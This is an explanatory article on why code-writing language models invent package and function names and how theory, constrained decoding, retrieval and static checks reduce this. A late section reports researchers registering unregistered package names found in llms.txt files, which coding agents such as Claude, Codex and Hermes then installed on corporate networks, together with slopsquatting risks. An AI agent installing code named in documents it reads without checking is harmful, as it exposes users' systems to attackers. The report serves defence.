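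Eventually the adversary rules out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the secret language, and the secret language then stays in the chain permanently. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, every set further along the chain is then a subset of the secret language, so strings from those sets are safe. But the algorithm can't detect when this has happened, so it has to keep moving to smaller sets in case the current one is still too large.

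*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of number sets for which this works badly. For each positive whole number *i*, the set *L*ᵢ contains the whole numbers from 1 to *i* and all those from 2ⁱ upwards. So *L*₁ contains every positive whole number, *L*₂ leaves out only 3, and *L*₃ leaves out 4 to 7. The adversary chooses *L*₁ and counts upwards from 1.

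| Turn | Number shown | Smallest set on the chain | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *L*₁: all numbers | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | *L*₂: 1–2, and 4 upwards | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | *L*₃: 1–3, and 8 upwards | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | *L*₄: 1–4, and 16 upwards | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | *L*₅: 1–5, and 32 upwards | 32 |

When the adversary shows 3, for example, the algorithm rules out *L*₂ because it doesn't contain 3, and moves to *L*₃. If the secret set had been *L*₅, the replies 8 and 16 would have been wrong, but this caution would have made every reply from 32 onwards right.

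But the secret set is *L*₁, so any number would have been correct, and the algorithm still produces only powers of two. It produces nine of the first 1,000 numbers before the adversary does, and 19 of the first million, so its share shrinks towards zero. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model produces only a small part of its possible valid outputs. A code generator with the same fault might write endless valid programs that each print a different number.

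### Full breadth needs counterexamples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether some other algorithm could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that in most interesting cases none can. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The training data are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every string in the secret language a positive probability and all other strings none.
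- No algorithm can win Gold's game, in which it has to name the language, for this list of candidates.
- For any trained generator and any string, a procedure can decide whether the generator could ever produce that string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this holds for every system that writes token by token, even if it uses tools such as a code interpreter.
- As the training data grow, the set of strings the generator can produce has to match the unseen part of the language exactly, with a probability that approaches 100%.

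The proof is by contradiction. If such a generator's possible outputs matched the language, one could identify the secret candidate by testing strings against both the generator and the candidates. The second condition rules this out.

Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Later work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju removed the third condition for lists that fail a slightly different test from Gold's.

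The theorem's validity requirement is very strict. An ordinary language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so it fails the requirement even if it would almost never write an invented name. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how often a model with widely varied output has to make mistakes.

The impossibility also disappears if the training data include strings labelled as not belonging to the language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and full breadth are then possible together for every numbered list. They see this as a reason to give models feedback after pretraining.

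### Covering half of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for a fixed share of the language and not all of it. They put the strings of the language in some order, such as from most to least important. Let *a*(*n*) be the number of the first *n* strings that the algorithm produces before the adversary shows them. The lower density is

lim inf *a*(*n*)/*n* as *n* → ∞,

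the lowest level that the share keeps coming back to as *n* grows. For the powers of two in the table above it is zero. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that makes finitely many mistakes and has a lower density of at least 1/8 for every numbered list, so the collapse in the table isn't a necessary price of validity.

*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, November 2025) raised the guaranteed share to 1/2. No algorithm with fixed rules can do better, even if it knows the secret language, because the adversary can always show the earliest string that neither side has used yet.

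Cai and colleagues reached the same share in August 2026 with a simpler algorithm, and the proof has been checked in the proof language Lean. Their algorithm follows the same chain of sets, but it tries a smaller set only after keeping the current one for 2^τ turns, where *τ* goes up by one with every change of set. If the adversary shows a string that is not in the smaller set, the algorithm goes back to a larger one.

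After an initial period, at most log₂ *n* of the first *n* strings can cause this problem before the algorithm has produced them, which is about 20 of the first million. For each of the other strings that the adversary produces first, the algorithm has already produced one that comes earlier in the order. The algorithm therefore produces at least about half of the first *n* strings.

The guaranteed share is only half mostly because the players take turns, rather than because the algorithm gives up much variety. The adversary shows every string that the algorithm doesn't reach first. Cai and colleagues note that an algorithm allowed *q* replies per turn covers *q*/(*q* + 1) of the language, so nine replies per turn would give 90%. Random choices raise the best possible share to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if the adversary has to fix the order of the strings in advance.

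Real training data never contain every valid program. Kleinberg and Wei's November paper allows for this by letting the adversary leave some strings out permanently. If the strings it shows have a lower density of *α* in the language, an algorithm can still make only finitely many errors and produce output with a lower density of *α*/2. For example, if the adversary shows a tenth of the language, the output can cover 5% of it. The output can consist entirely of strings that the adversary never shows.

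### Allowing some errors for ever

In all these games the algorithm must eventually stop making mistakes, which no deployed model does. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) instead allows mistakes to continue at a limited rate. An algorithm meets the rate *β* if the share of turns with a wrong reply is at most *β* in the long run. Even with *β* = 0, it can make infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share of all turns approaches zero.

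In one of their examples, every node of a tree has two branches. A node at depth *d* holds *d* strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the adversary shows one string from a node, the algorithm can safely output the node's other strings. It has to guess only when the adversary has shown all of them, because either branch could come next. Showing every string in 100 nodes takes the adversary at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 turns, so at most about 2% of the replies up to then are wrong. After 500,500 turns, the limit is about 0.2%. But the mistakes never stop, because the adversary can always take the branch that the algorithm didn't guess.

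Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every error rate *β* above zero, some collection of languages allows an algorithm to achieve *β* but no lower rate. They can also fix the breadth at any level up to 1/2 and find a collection for which neither the error rate nor the breadth can be improved. If the secret language can be any infinite set of whole numbers, an adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever giving a correct reply.

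The hierarchy exists only for collections too large to put in a numbered list, such as all the endless paths through the tree. For collections that fit in a numbered list, an algorithm can achieve a breadth of 1/2 while making only finitely many errors. Anything people can specify in a finite document fits in such a list, including every version of every documented library. The hierarchy therefore doesn't prove that a model must sometimes hallucinate to be able to generate at all.

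### Programs that can be checked

These results can be applied to code by treating the language as the set of all programs that use only real names from one version of pandas. The list of names is finite, but the set of programs is infinite, as the game requires. During pretraining, a model is in roughly the algorithm's position. Its training data contains a lot of working code and relatively few examples labeled as using a function that doesn't exist, although forum posts about error messages provide some.

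In the game, the algorithm can't check whether a string belongs to the secret language, but a finished coding tool doesn't have that restriction. A programmer can look up whether a package exists on PyPI, use a compiler to check a program's types, or run a test. A failed check is the kind of counterexample that Kalavasis and colleagues found sufficient for full breadth.

With a perfectly reliable check, a computer could go through all possible texts from shortest to longest and output only those that pass. It would make no errors and would eventually produce every valid program, including those nobody has written. This method is far too slow to use, but it shows that the impossibility of combining validity with full breadth comes from missing feedback, not from recombination itself. Kalai and Vempala make a related point about summaries of a given document. They see no clear statistical reason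 for errors there, because a system that can compare its text with the source can discard the mistakes.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the check. A PyPI lookup can confirm that a package exists but not that it does what the code needs, and a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If "valid" means "does what the user wanted", there is usually no complete check, so the tool's situation is partly that of the game without feedback.

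The theorems also assume that the algorithm has unlimited time and that the language never changes, but maintainers keep releasing new versions of their libraries. Under the theorems' assumptions the mistakes eventually end, but for infinite lists there is no stated limit on how long this takes, and the algorithm can't tell when it has made its last mistake. Retreating to a safe set is still useful in practice. A tool that doesn't know which version of a library the user has can restrict itself to functions that exist in all the likely versions. It would then avoid `tf.Session()`, for example, but also the newest functions.

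Breadth is harder to apply to code than validity, because lower density depends on the order of the strings and there is no agreed ranking of all programs by importance. Cai and colleagues partly address this by proving that one algorithm can reach the same share under any finite number of rankings at once. But two programs that differ only in their variable names count as two strings, so an algorithm could score well under some rankings while offering a programmer few different ideas. The variety that real models lose has to be measured in other ways.

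## Allowing only real names during generation

Constrained decoding checks the text while the model is writing it. At each step, the software blocks every next token that would break a stated rule. If the rule is that install commands may only name listed packages, the model can't complete any other name. This avoids generating whole programs and discarding the invalid ones, which is slow because a single wrong name means throwing out the whole program.

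### A list of four packages

After the model scores every possible next token, the software works out which ones the rule allows. It then applies a mask, which sets the other tokens' scores to minus infinity and so makes their probability zero. The probabilities of the allowed tokens rise to add up to 100%, and the software picks one as usual.

Suppose the list contains only `protobuf`, `pillow`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`. To find the allowed tokens quickly, the software turns the list into a prefix automaton, a map of every way a listed name can begin. Each state is one beginning, and each arrow adds a character. Arrows lead from the start to `p` and `g`, from `p` to `pr` and `pi`, and from `google-` to `google-a` and `google-c`. To check a token such as `proto`, the software follows one arrow per character and blocks the token if any arrow is missing. It allows a space or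 line break, which ends the name, only after a complete listed name.

The table shows the Protocol Buffers example with this list applied, assuming that none of the "other" tokens fits a listed name. The probabilities are again made up.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` | `google` 35%, `proto` 30%, `pillow` 1%, other 34% | `google` 53%, `proto` 45%, `pillow` 2% |
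| `pip install google` | `-` 90%, other 10% | `-` 100% |
| `pip install google-` | `proto` 60%, `auth` 3%, `cloud` 2%, other 35% | `auth` 60%, `cloud` 40% |

Greedy decoding picks `google`, then `-`, then `auth`. The mask prevents the invented name `google-protobuf`, but a user who asked about Protocol Buffers gets Google's login library instead.

### PackMonitor

Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, which applies this method to a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. Masking the whole answer would make ordinary sentences impossible, so a parser follows the model's output and switches the mask on only for install commands. It uses the markers around code blocks to separate code from explanation, then finds lines that begin with `pip install`. The mask applies to every package name in the command and switches off at the end of the line.

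Building an automaton for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, which is too long to repeat for every answer. PackMonitor therefore builds it once, saves it, and loads the saved copy in less than a tenth of a second. Without the saved copy, PackMonitor made answers take 2.8 to 6.2 times as long.

The researchers tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion weights. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote 1,000 programming requests for each of them, looking for requests that would provoke invented packages. The middle columns give the rates without PackMonitor:

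| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per response | Time per answer with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 11.6% | × 1.13 |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 2.7% | × 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 8.2% | × 1.08 |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 6.4% | × 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 1.8% | × 1.07 |

PackMonitor reduced both rates to zero for all five models. Fine-tuning, which the paper tested on other questions, still left some invented packages. PackMonitor's rates are zero by design, because the model can't complete an unlisted name once the parser has recognised the command.

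The experiment didn't test whether the packages that replaced the invented ones were useful, so an answer that recommended `google-auth` for Protocol Buffers would have counted as a success. Liu and colleagues do reasonably conclude that PackMonitor doesn't prevent invented names by stopping models from recommending packages. DeepSeek-Coder mentioned 1,847 packages without PackMonitor, 155 of them invented, and 1,648 with it. The totals with and without PackMonitor were also similar for three of the other models, while CodeLlama's rose from 1,004 to 1,514 with it.

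They also tested the models' general programming ability on HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained programming exercises. Every model scored exactly the same with and without PackMonitor; DeepSeek-Coder, for example, scored 72.6% both times. But HumanEval exercises don't call for install commands, so the mask would hardly ever have switched on. The result shows that the parser doesn't interfere with ordinary code, but the test could hardly have revealed any harm from the mask itself.

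PackMonitor covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers. A model can still write an invented package name in an import statement, such as `import tabletidy_lite`, or in a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the packages a project needs. The same method would work for npm with a different list and a different command.

### Names that depend on the surrounding code

For functions and parameters, the list of valid names changes from line to line. After `np.`, it contains NumPy's functions, and after `exams.`, it contains the methods and attributes of a pandas table. After an object from the user's own project, the list depends on the project's files.

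*Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents an early solution. It uses the same kind of analysis that code editors use to list available names when someone types a dot after an object. When the model writes a dot, the software works out the object's type from the whole project and its libraries, looks up the names that belong to that type, and masks out all other names until the model has completed one of them. In one example, two models used the names `host` and `port` on an object that had neither. With the mask, the smaller model wrote names that the project did define.

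The team tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects, all published after the models' training data ended. They counted a method as a success if at least one of six attempts compiled as part of the full project. With the mask, the success rate of SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion weights, rose from 60% to 73%. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a far larger model, reached 63% without the mask. The mask improved accuracy in picking the next name most when the names were long and unusual, as they often are in private code. Because the analysis reads the project itself, its list would include `load_exam_results()` if somebody had already written that function.

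A real name can still have the wrong type for its place in the code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended the rule to types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. In one of their examples, a program has a number called `num`, and the model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes text, so closing the bracket here would cause an error. The software searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue with it. To save time, the software checks a token only after the model picks it. With the smallest model tested, the first pick was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

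When six models wrote new programs, this method reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set of exercises and 56% on another. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% on average, in relative terms, because a program can compile and still give wrong answers. The typical exercise took 39% longer on the first set and 52% longer on the second. Some errors remained because the model never finished the program. For example, when CodeLlama was prevented from using `.sort` on a number, it wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding operations until it reached its output limit.

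Python is harder to constrain because programs usually don't declare types. Take an unfinished function:

```python
def best(table):
    return table.
```

Nothing here shows whether `table` is a pandas table, a list or something else. The software can allow every name, which doesn't prevent invented names, or guess the type and risk blocking correct code. Pandas also lets programs use column names as attributes. `exams.hours` is correct because the exam program created a column called `hours`. If the columns come from a file, their names can't be determined from the code alone.

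Agrawal and colleagues point out that even for Java, tools that analyse unfinished programs sometimes suggest wrong names and omit right ones. Functions that belong directly to a library are easier to check. For example, a list of the names in the installed version of NumPy is enough to block `np.linear_regression`.

All these methods need the model's probabilities. Mündler and colleagues note that commercial services generally return only the chosen tokens, so users can't add their own mask. The provider has to build it in, as some have done for JSON, a common data format.

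### How a mask distorts the model's choice

In the example with four packages, the model without the mask is about 30 times as likely to write `protobuf` as `google-auth`, assuming that `buf` nearly always follows `proto`. A fair restriction would keep this ratio, but random sampling under the mask produces `protobuf` 45% of the time and `google-auth` 32% of the time. This happens because the mask acts too late. It allows `google` because two listed names begin that way, and when it then blocks `proto`, only very unlikely names remain.

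Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed how to calculate the fair probabilities. Let *p* be the model's probability for a token, and let *c* be the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce something the rule allows. The probability of picking the token should then be

*p*′ = *p* × *c* / (sum of *p* × *c* over all tokens).

A mask effectively sets *c* to 1 for every token it allows. The true value is 0.9 × (0.03 + 0.02) = 4.5% for `google` and close to 100% for `proto` and `pillow`. With these values, the weights are about 1.6 for `google`, 30 for `proto` and 1 for `pillow`, so `protobuf` gets 92%.

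Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with strings of five binary digits. Their rule allowed `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), which proposes a lightweight correction, explains that a model with no preference among these 17 strings should write `00000` once in 17 attempts. Under a mask it does so half of the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half of the time and can then only add more zeros. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string ending in 1, about 90% of its answers ended in 1 without the mask, but only 30% did with it.

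Computing *c* exactly is generally impractical because *c* depends on everything the model might write next. Park and colleagues estimate it by generating many outputs and noting which beginnings lead to blocked tokens. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that these estimates can take thousands of outputs to start converging.

A package name is short enough for a simpler method. The software can let the model finish the name, look it up, and have the model try again if the name isn't listed. In the example, about a third of the attempts would succeed, and 92% of those would be `protobuf`. The method requires random sampling, since greedy decoding would repeat the same wrong name.

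For functions, *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the software go back and change earlier tokens. In the paper's example, a program needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave the outdated name `matrix_rank` a probability of 57%, the current name `linalg.matrix_rank` 19%, and `matrix_power`, a real function that does something else, only 0.2%. With an ordinary mask, `matrix_power` rose to 58%, because the model began with `matrix_` and the mask then blocked `rank`. Because AdapTrack has blocked 99.6% of the probability at this point, it lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60% to under 1%, so it will almost certainly go back and try another beginning.

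The team tested this with 419 TensorFlow functions that version 2 of the library keeps only under a longer name. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek Coder wrote the correct version 2 name in 6% of cases without a mask, 11% with one and 51% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures for Qwen2.5 Coder were 22%, 36% and 49%. An ordinary mask helped, but many answers still went wrong because of how they began. Even with AdapTrack, about half of the answers differed from the function the programmer had used, although the software had access to every valid name.

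### Real packages that are the wrong ones

PyPI contains so many packages that a wrong name may well be on the list. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of package hallucinations, and all four existed:

| Name the model gives | What PyPI has under that name | Package the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
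| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory | `haystack-ai`, for building applications with language models |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `pil` | A long-dormant package | `pillow` |

PackMonitor would let all of these through. A successful lookup can mean little. When Schipper's script collected install commands from coding agents' records, it mistakenly picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", and all three were registered package names.

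A public list also contains malicious packages, and updating it can add more. If the list is a month old, the mask blocks every package published since then. Updating the list fixes this, but if a slopsquatter has registered an invented name in the meantime, the mask will start allowing that name.

A mask based on public lists can also block the correct names of private packages. Schipper's agents proposed 34 different packages in a month, and the only one missing from the public registries was `argos-mcp`, a tool that Schipper had written and never published. Liu and colleagues let users supply their own list to allow for such cases. A company could add its private packages and leave out everything its staff haven't approved, but the model then couldn't recommend a useful package that nobody had reviewed.

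### Restricting names and restricting text

A mask on package names affects only a few tokens in an answer, so the model can still write new programs around those names. Rules for the whole text can do far more damage. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. When a mask enforced the rule, the model wrote about "computionl modeles" because it kept starting words that it couldn't finish without an A.

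Even a small restriction on form can lower a model's score, as Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They tested models on TOML, a format for configuration files. When the mask allowed all valid TOML, the share of files that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 31% to 48% for a model with 2 billion weights. It stayed at 62.5% for one with 80 billion, which made hardly any syntax errors anyway. When the mask also banned the optional space before an equals sign, so that the models had to write `level= 3` instead of `level = 3`, the larger model's score dropped to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The ban didn't limit what information a file could contain, but it blocked the spacing that the model nearly always used.

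A rule that restricts names can do similar damage if it leaves out valid ones. Biagiola and colleagues retested Mündler and colleagues' type-checking software with the same six models and found that it usually reduced the number of correct programs. At a low temperature, Qwen2.5 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 82% to 72%.

Mündler and colleagues used the mask only to rewrite programs that had failed to compile without it, because the software doesn't support all of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues applied it from the start to every program, including those that would have been correct without it. Rewriting only the failed programs is sensible in practice, but the gains from doing so don't show that masking every program is harmless. Without the mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the software would have rejected 982 of them.

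One of the rejected programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. The model called `isPalindrome` and defined it a few lines later, which is normal in TypeScript. With the mask on, it could call only functions that already existed. After writing `is`, it had to continue with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer.

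When the model writes the call to `isPalindrome`, the function doesn't exist, just as `np.linear_regression` doesn't. The model defines `isPalindrome` later, but a rule based only on the text so far can't predict that. A tool can still block unknown names after `np.`, since the model isn't writing NumPy itself. For the program's own functions, it is safer to check that each one has a definition after the program is finished.

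## Supplying documentation and testing the code

Constrained decoding limits which names a model can write, but it doesn't provide information about what they mean. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies that information by searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. The search step is an ordinary search engine, but its results go to the model instead of the user. The model uses them to write its answer, which can be a program that appears in none of the documents.

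### Finding the right page

The collection may hold library manuals, a registry's package names and descriptions, or the files of the user's own project. A private function such as `load_exam_results()` would appear only in the project files.

The user's request often makes a poor search query. Someone who wants exam results "from best to worst" may not mention sorting. Jain and colleagues therefore let the model write the call from memory and use that call as the search query. A wrong call such as `exams.sort_values("mark", descending=True)` still contains the function's name, so the search can find the manual page that lists the correct parameter, `ascending`. The model then tries again with the page in its prompt. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a method for machine-learning programs, identifies the functions the task needs before it searches, and treats real and invented functions differently.

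Many systems rank pages with BM25, a formula for keyword search. Each query word that appears on a page adds

idf × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

to the page's score. The weight idf is higher for words that few pages contain, *f* is the number of times the word appears on the page, and *L* is the page's length divided by the average length. Typical values for the constants are *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. On a page of average length, a word that appears once then adds 1 × idf, and a word that appears ten times adds only 1.96 × idf. The main alternative turns each text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and looks for pages whose numbers resemble the query's. This can match texts that share a meaning but no words.

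Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, compared the two methods on four less common Python libraries. Each task showed a few lines of code and the expected output, and the model had to supply the missing call. For example, if the arrays were [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the output was [5, 7, 9], the answer was the addition function `ivy.add`. BM25 ranked the right page among its top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, depending on the library and on errors the team had deliberately added to the manuals. The better of two embedding methods did so for 21% to 72%. Literal matching works well for code because a function has one exact name.

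Putting the top five retrieved documentation pages in the prompt raised the average score of four models on Ibis, a data library, from 19% to 57%. With only the right page, the average reached 74%. Without documentation, the models did much better on pandas than on Ibis, averaging 56%, and retrieval still raised that average to 80%.

These gains are upper limits, because each page included the example the task was based on, though without its output. The team also tested 133 functions from the Ivy library, this time with an example on the page that differed from the task. Given the right page, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B still improved from 56% to 83%, and the 7B version from 44% to 66%. The 7B version reached 78% when the page had no example. Models often copied the example even when the task called for something else.

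This probably explains why two studies disagree about which part of a manual matters most. Chen and colleagues found that removing the examples hurt performance most in their main test, while removing the parameter list made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues, whose manual pages didn't reveal the answer, found that the parameters were crucial. Including the right function's name in the prompt raised the share of valid calls from 42% to 53% for StarCoder2-3B, a small model. Adding a list of required and optional parameters raised it to 87%. The full manual page added only two more points and used 13 times as many tokens.

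### When the wrong page comes back

A search can return the documentation page for a similar function. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the model needed `starts_with`, but the results also included `ends_with`, and the model used `ends_with`. It solved the task when it saw only the right page.

Jain and colleagues measured this kind of harm with their cloud-service tasks, which had shown that models do far worse on functions that rarely appear in public code. They set up a search that returned one documentation page, which was the right one only half of the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid, grouped by how often the function appears in public code.

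| Documentation in the prompt | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 79% | 39% | 66% |
| Always one page | 55% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| One page when needed | 94% | 82% | 55% | 75% |

Always adding a documentation page helped GPT-4o with the rarest functions but sharply reduced its accuracy on the common ones, which it already handled well. If it got 95% of the common calls right with the right page, it must have got only about 14% right with the wrong one, so it seems to have followed the page over what it had learned in training nearly every time.

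In the last row, the software searches only if the function in the model's first attempt doesn't exist, or if the model gave any token of the function's name a probability below 80%. With this rule, the software searched for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rarest when GPT-4o wrote the code, and GPT-4o still got 45% of the rarest calls wrong. A better search would also reduce the harm from retrieval. Retrieval hurt StarCoder2-3B on common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time.

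### Seven defences against invented packages

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval with six other ways of reducing invented packages without retraining the model. They gave eight small open models 1,000 programming requests in each of four languages and asked for a list of useful packages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written each request from the description of a popular package. The rates below are the share of package mentions that were invented, averaged over all 32 combinations of model and language, with standard-library modules counted as real.

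| Defence | How it works | Invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary random sampling | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | Adds five search results from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | The model reviews and revises its own list up to five times | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Another model chooses the token when the top choice has a probability below 40% | 26.5% |
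| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger predictor rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa only where the model is uncertain | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late layers | 38.0% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations, according to the full results, although the paper's abstract puts the number at 18. Its effect depended heavily on the language:

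| Language | No defence | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |

In JavaScript, retrieval raised the hallucination rate of seven of the eight models, and Gemma 1B's went from 34% to 61%. (Mistral 7B also got slightly worse in Rust.) The JavaScript result is odd, because a model that copied its suggestions from npm would invent hardly any packages. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm collection or the search settings, so the cause is probably this setup rather than JavaScript.

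The results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. All four methods that adjust token probabilities (the last four in the first table) made the two DeepSeek models worse, and DoLa pushed one of them above 90% in Ruby. Without the DeepSeek models, nudging averages 17.1%, about the same as retrieval's 17.3%.

A model can keep its rate low by recommending almost nothing, or by recommending real packages that don't suit the task. Djire and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, Package Utility. For each request they draw up a reference set *R* of suitable packages and compare it with the set *G* that the model recommends. If |*G* ∩ *R*| is the number of packages in both sets, then

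precision = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|, recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|,

utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model recommends four packages and two of them are in a reference set of five, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its utility is 44%. A model that recommends no packages scores zero.

The team built the reference set in five ways. Four started with the package behind the request and added as many as nine others with the most similar descriptions. The fifth used the packages in code that the same model wrote for the request. Greedy decoding had the highest utility under all five definitions, followed by self-refinement and nudging. Since greedy decoding also lowered the rate of invented packages, the team concluded that it gave the best balance. The utility comparison doesn't appear to include retrieval, the defence with the lowest rate of invented packages,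 so it can't show whether retrieval also gives useful advice.

Some of the reported rates may also be copying errors. For Llama 3.1 8B and the larger DeepSeek model, the rates under greedy decoding and ordinary sampling are identical in all four languages, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The utility scores are rough too. They average only 15.5 out of 100 when the original package counts as the only right answer, but other packages may do the same job just as well. The fifth reference set is somewhat circular, because it compares a model's recommendations with its own later choices.

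Retrieval and self-refinement outperform the other defences more clearly when the request names a fabricated package. One or the other had the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations. On such requests in Python, Gemma 4B's rate was 77% without a defence, 38% with self-refinement and 11% with retrieval. Greedy decoding hardly helped any model, presumably because a name in the prompt is likely to be the model's top choice.

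### Documentation that names missing packages

Retrieval depends on the documents being correct. Many websites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, a plain summary of the site with links to its main pages, for AI systems to read. Howard (2024) proposed the format in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, giving the example of a coding agent that fetches a library's documentation to write a call correctly. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, two thirds of them generated by a plugin.

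In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup reported on 8,265 files they had found across 6,214 domains, including those of defence contractors, large technology companies and other big corporations. On 120 sites, a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including typing mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a model had hallucinated. The scan doesn't show how common each cause is.

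The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report that the first signal came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them."

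This is slopsquatting in which the agent doesn't need to invent a name. An agent that ignored the manual and relied on its memory might have been safer. The remedy is to look up the package separately, even when the instruction comes from the software's maker.

### Checking code without running it

Static analysis inspects the text of a finished program. Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright use the same kind of information as a type-based mask, but they report a wrong name or parameter instead of blocking it.

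Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested these two tools, and a simpler checker built from library manuals, on code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools detected 14% to 85% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of problems. They also raised many false alarms. On GPT-4's answers to DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, only half of the programs that Pyright flagged contained an error.

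The researchers reviewed 600 cases by hand, 200 from each benchmark. For each case, they also noted whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code, whether the warning identified the real problem, and whether any static tool could plausibly have found it.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 57% | 38% | 77% |
| ODEX | 19% | 4% | 71% |
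| BigCodeBench | 23% | 10% | 49% |

Better tools could close part of the gap. In pandas, for example, averaging one column gives a single number while averaging two gives a list of results, and a checker that doesn't track the difference will miss a later mistake. Other errors depend on what is in the data file, which a static tool doesn't read. The ceilings are also low partly because some of the errors the study counted as hallucinations came from vague requests or faulty tests and involved no invented code for a tool to find.

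A repair can easily make a program run without making it correct, for example by replacing an invented function with a real one that does the wrong thing. The team gave failed programs and their errors to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked it to fix them. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran without an error rose from 77% to 85%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 48% to 49%. For Gemma 2 2B, the share that ran rose from 47% to 78%, and the share with correct results rose from 6% to 10%. Adding warnings from Mypy or Pyright gave smaller gains on these problems.

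### Agents that read the error and try again

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) points out that coding agents act with the user's permissions. Most agents follow a loop in which the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next.

An agent could repair the exam program in three rounds. The first run stops at `import tabletidy_lite`, and the agent deletes the line because nothing else uses the package. The second stops at `np.linear_regression`, so the agent searches NumPy's manual and switches to `np.polyfit`, which fits a line to the data. The third stops at `descending=True`, which the agent changes to `ascending=False`. The first draft still contained all three errors, but the user receives a working program.

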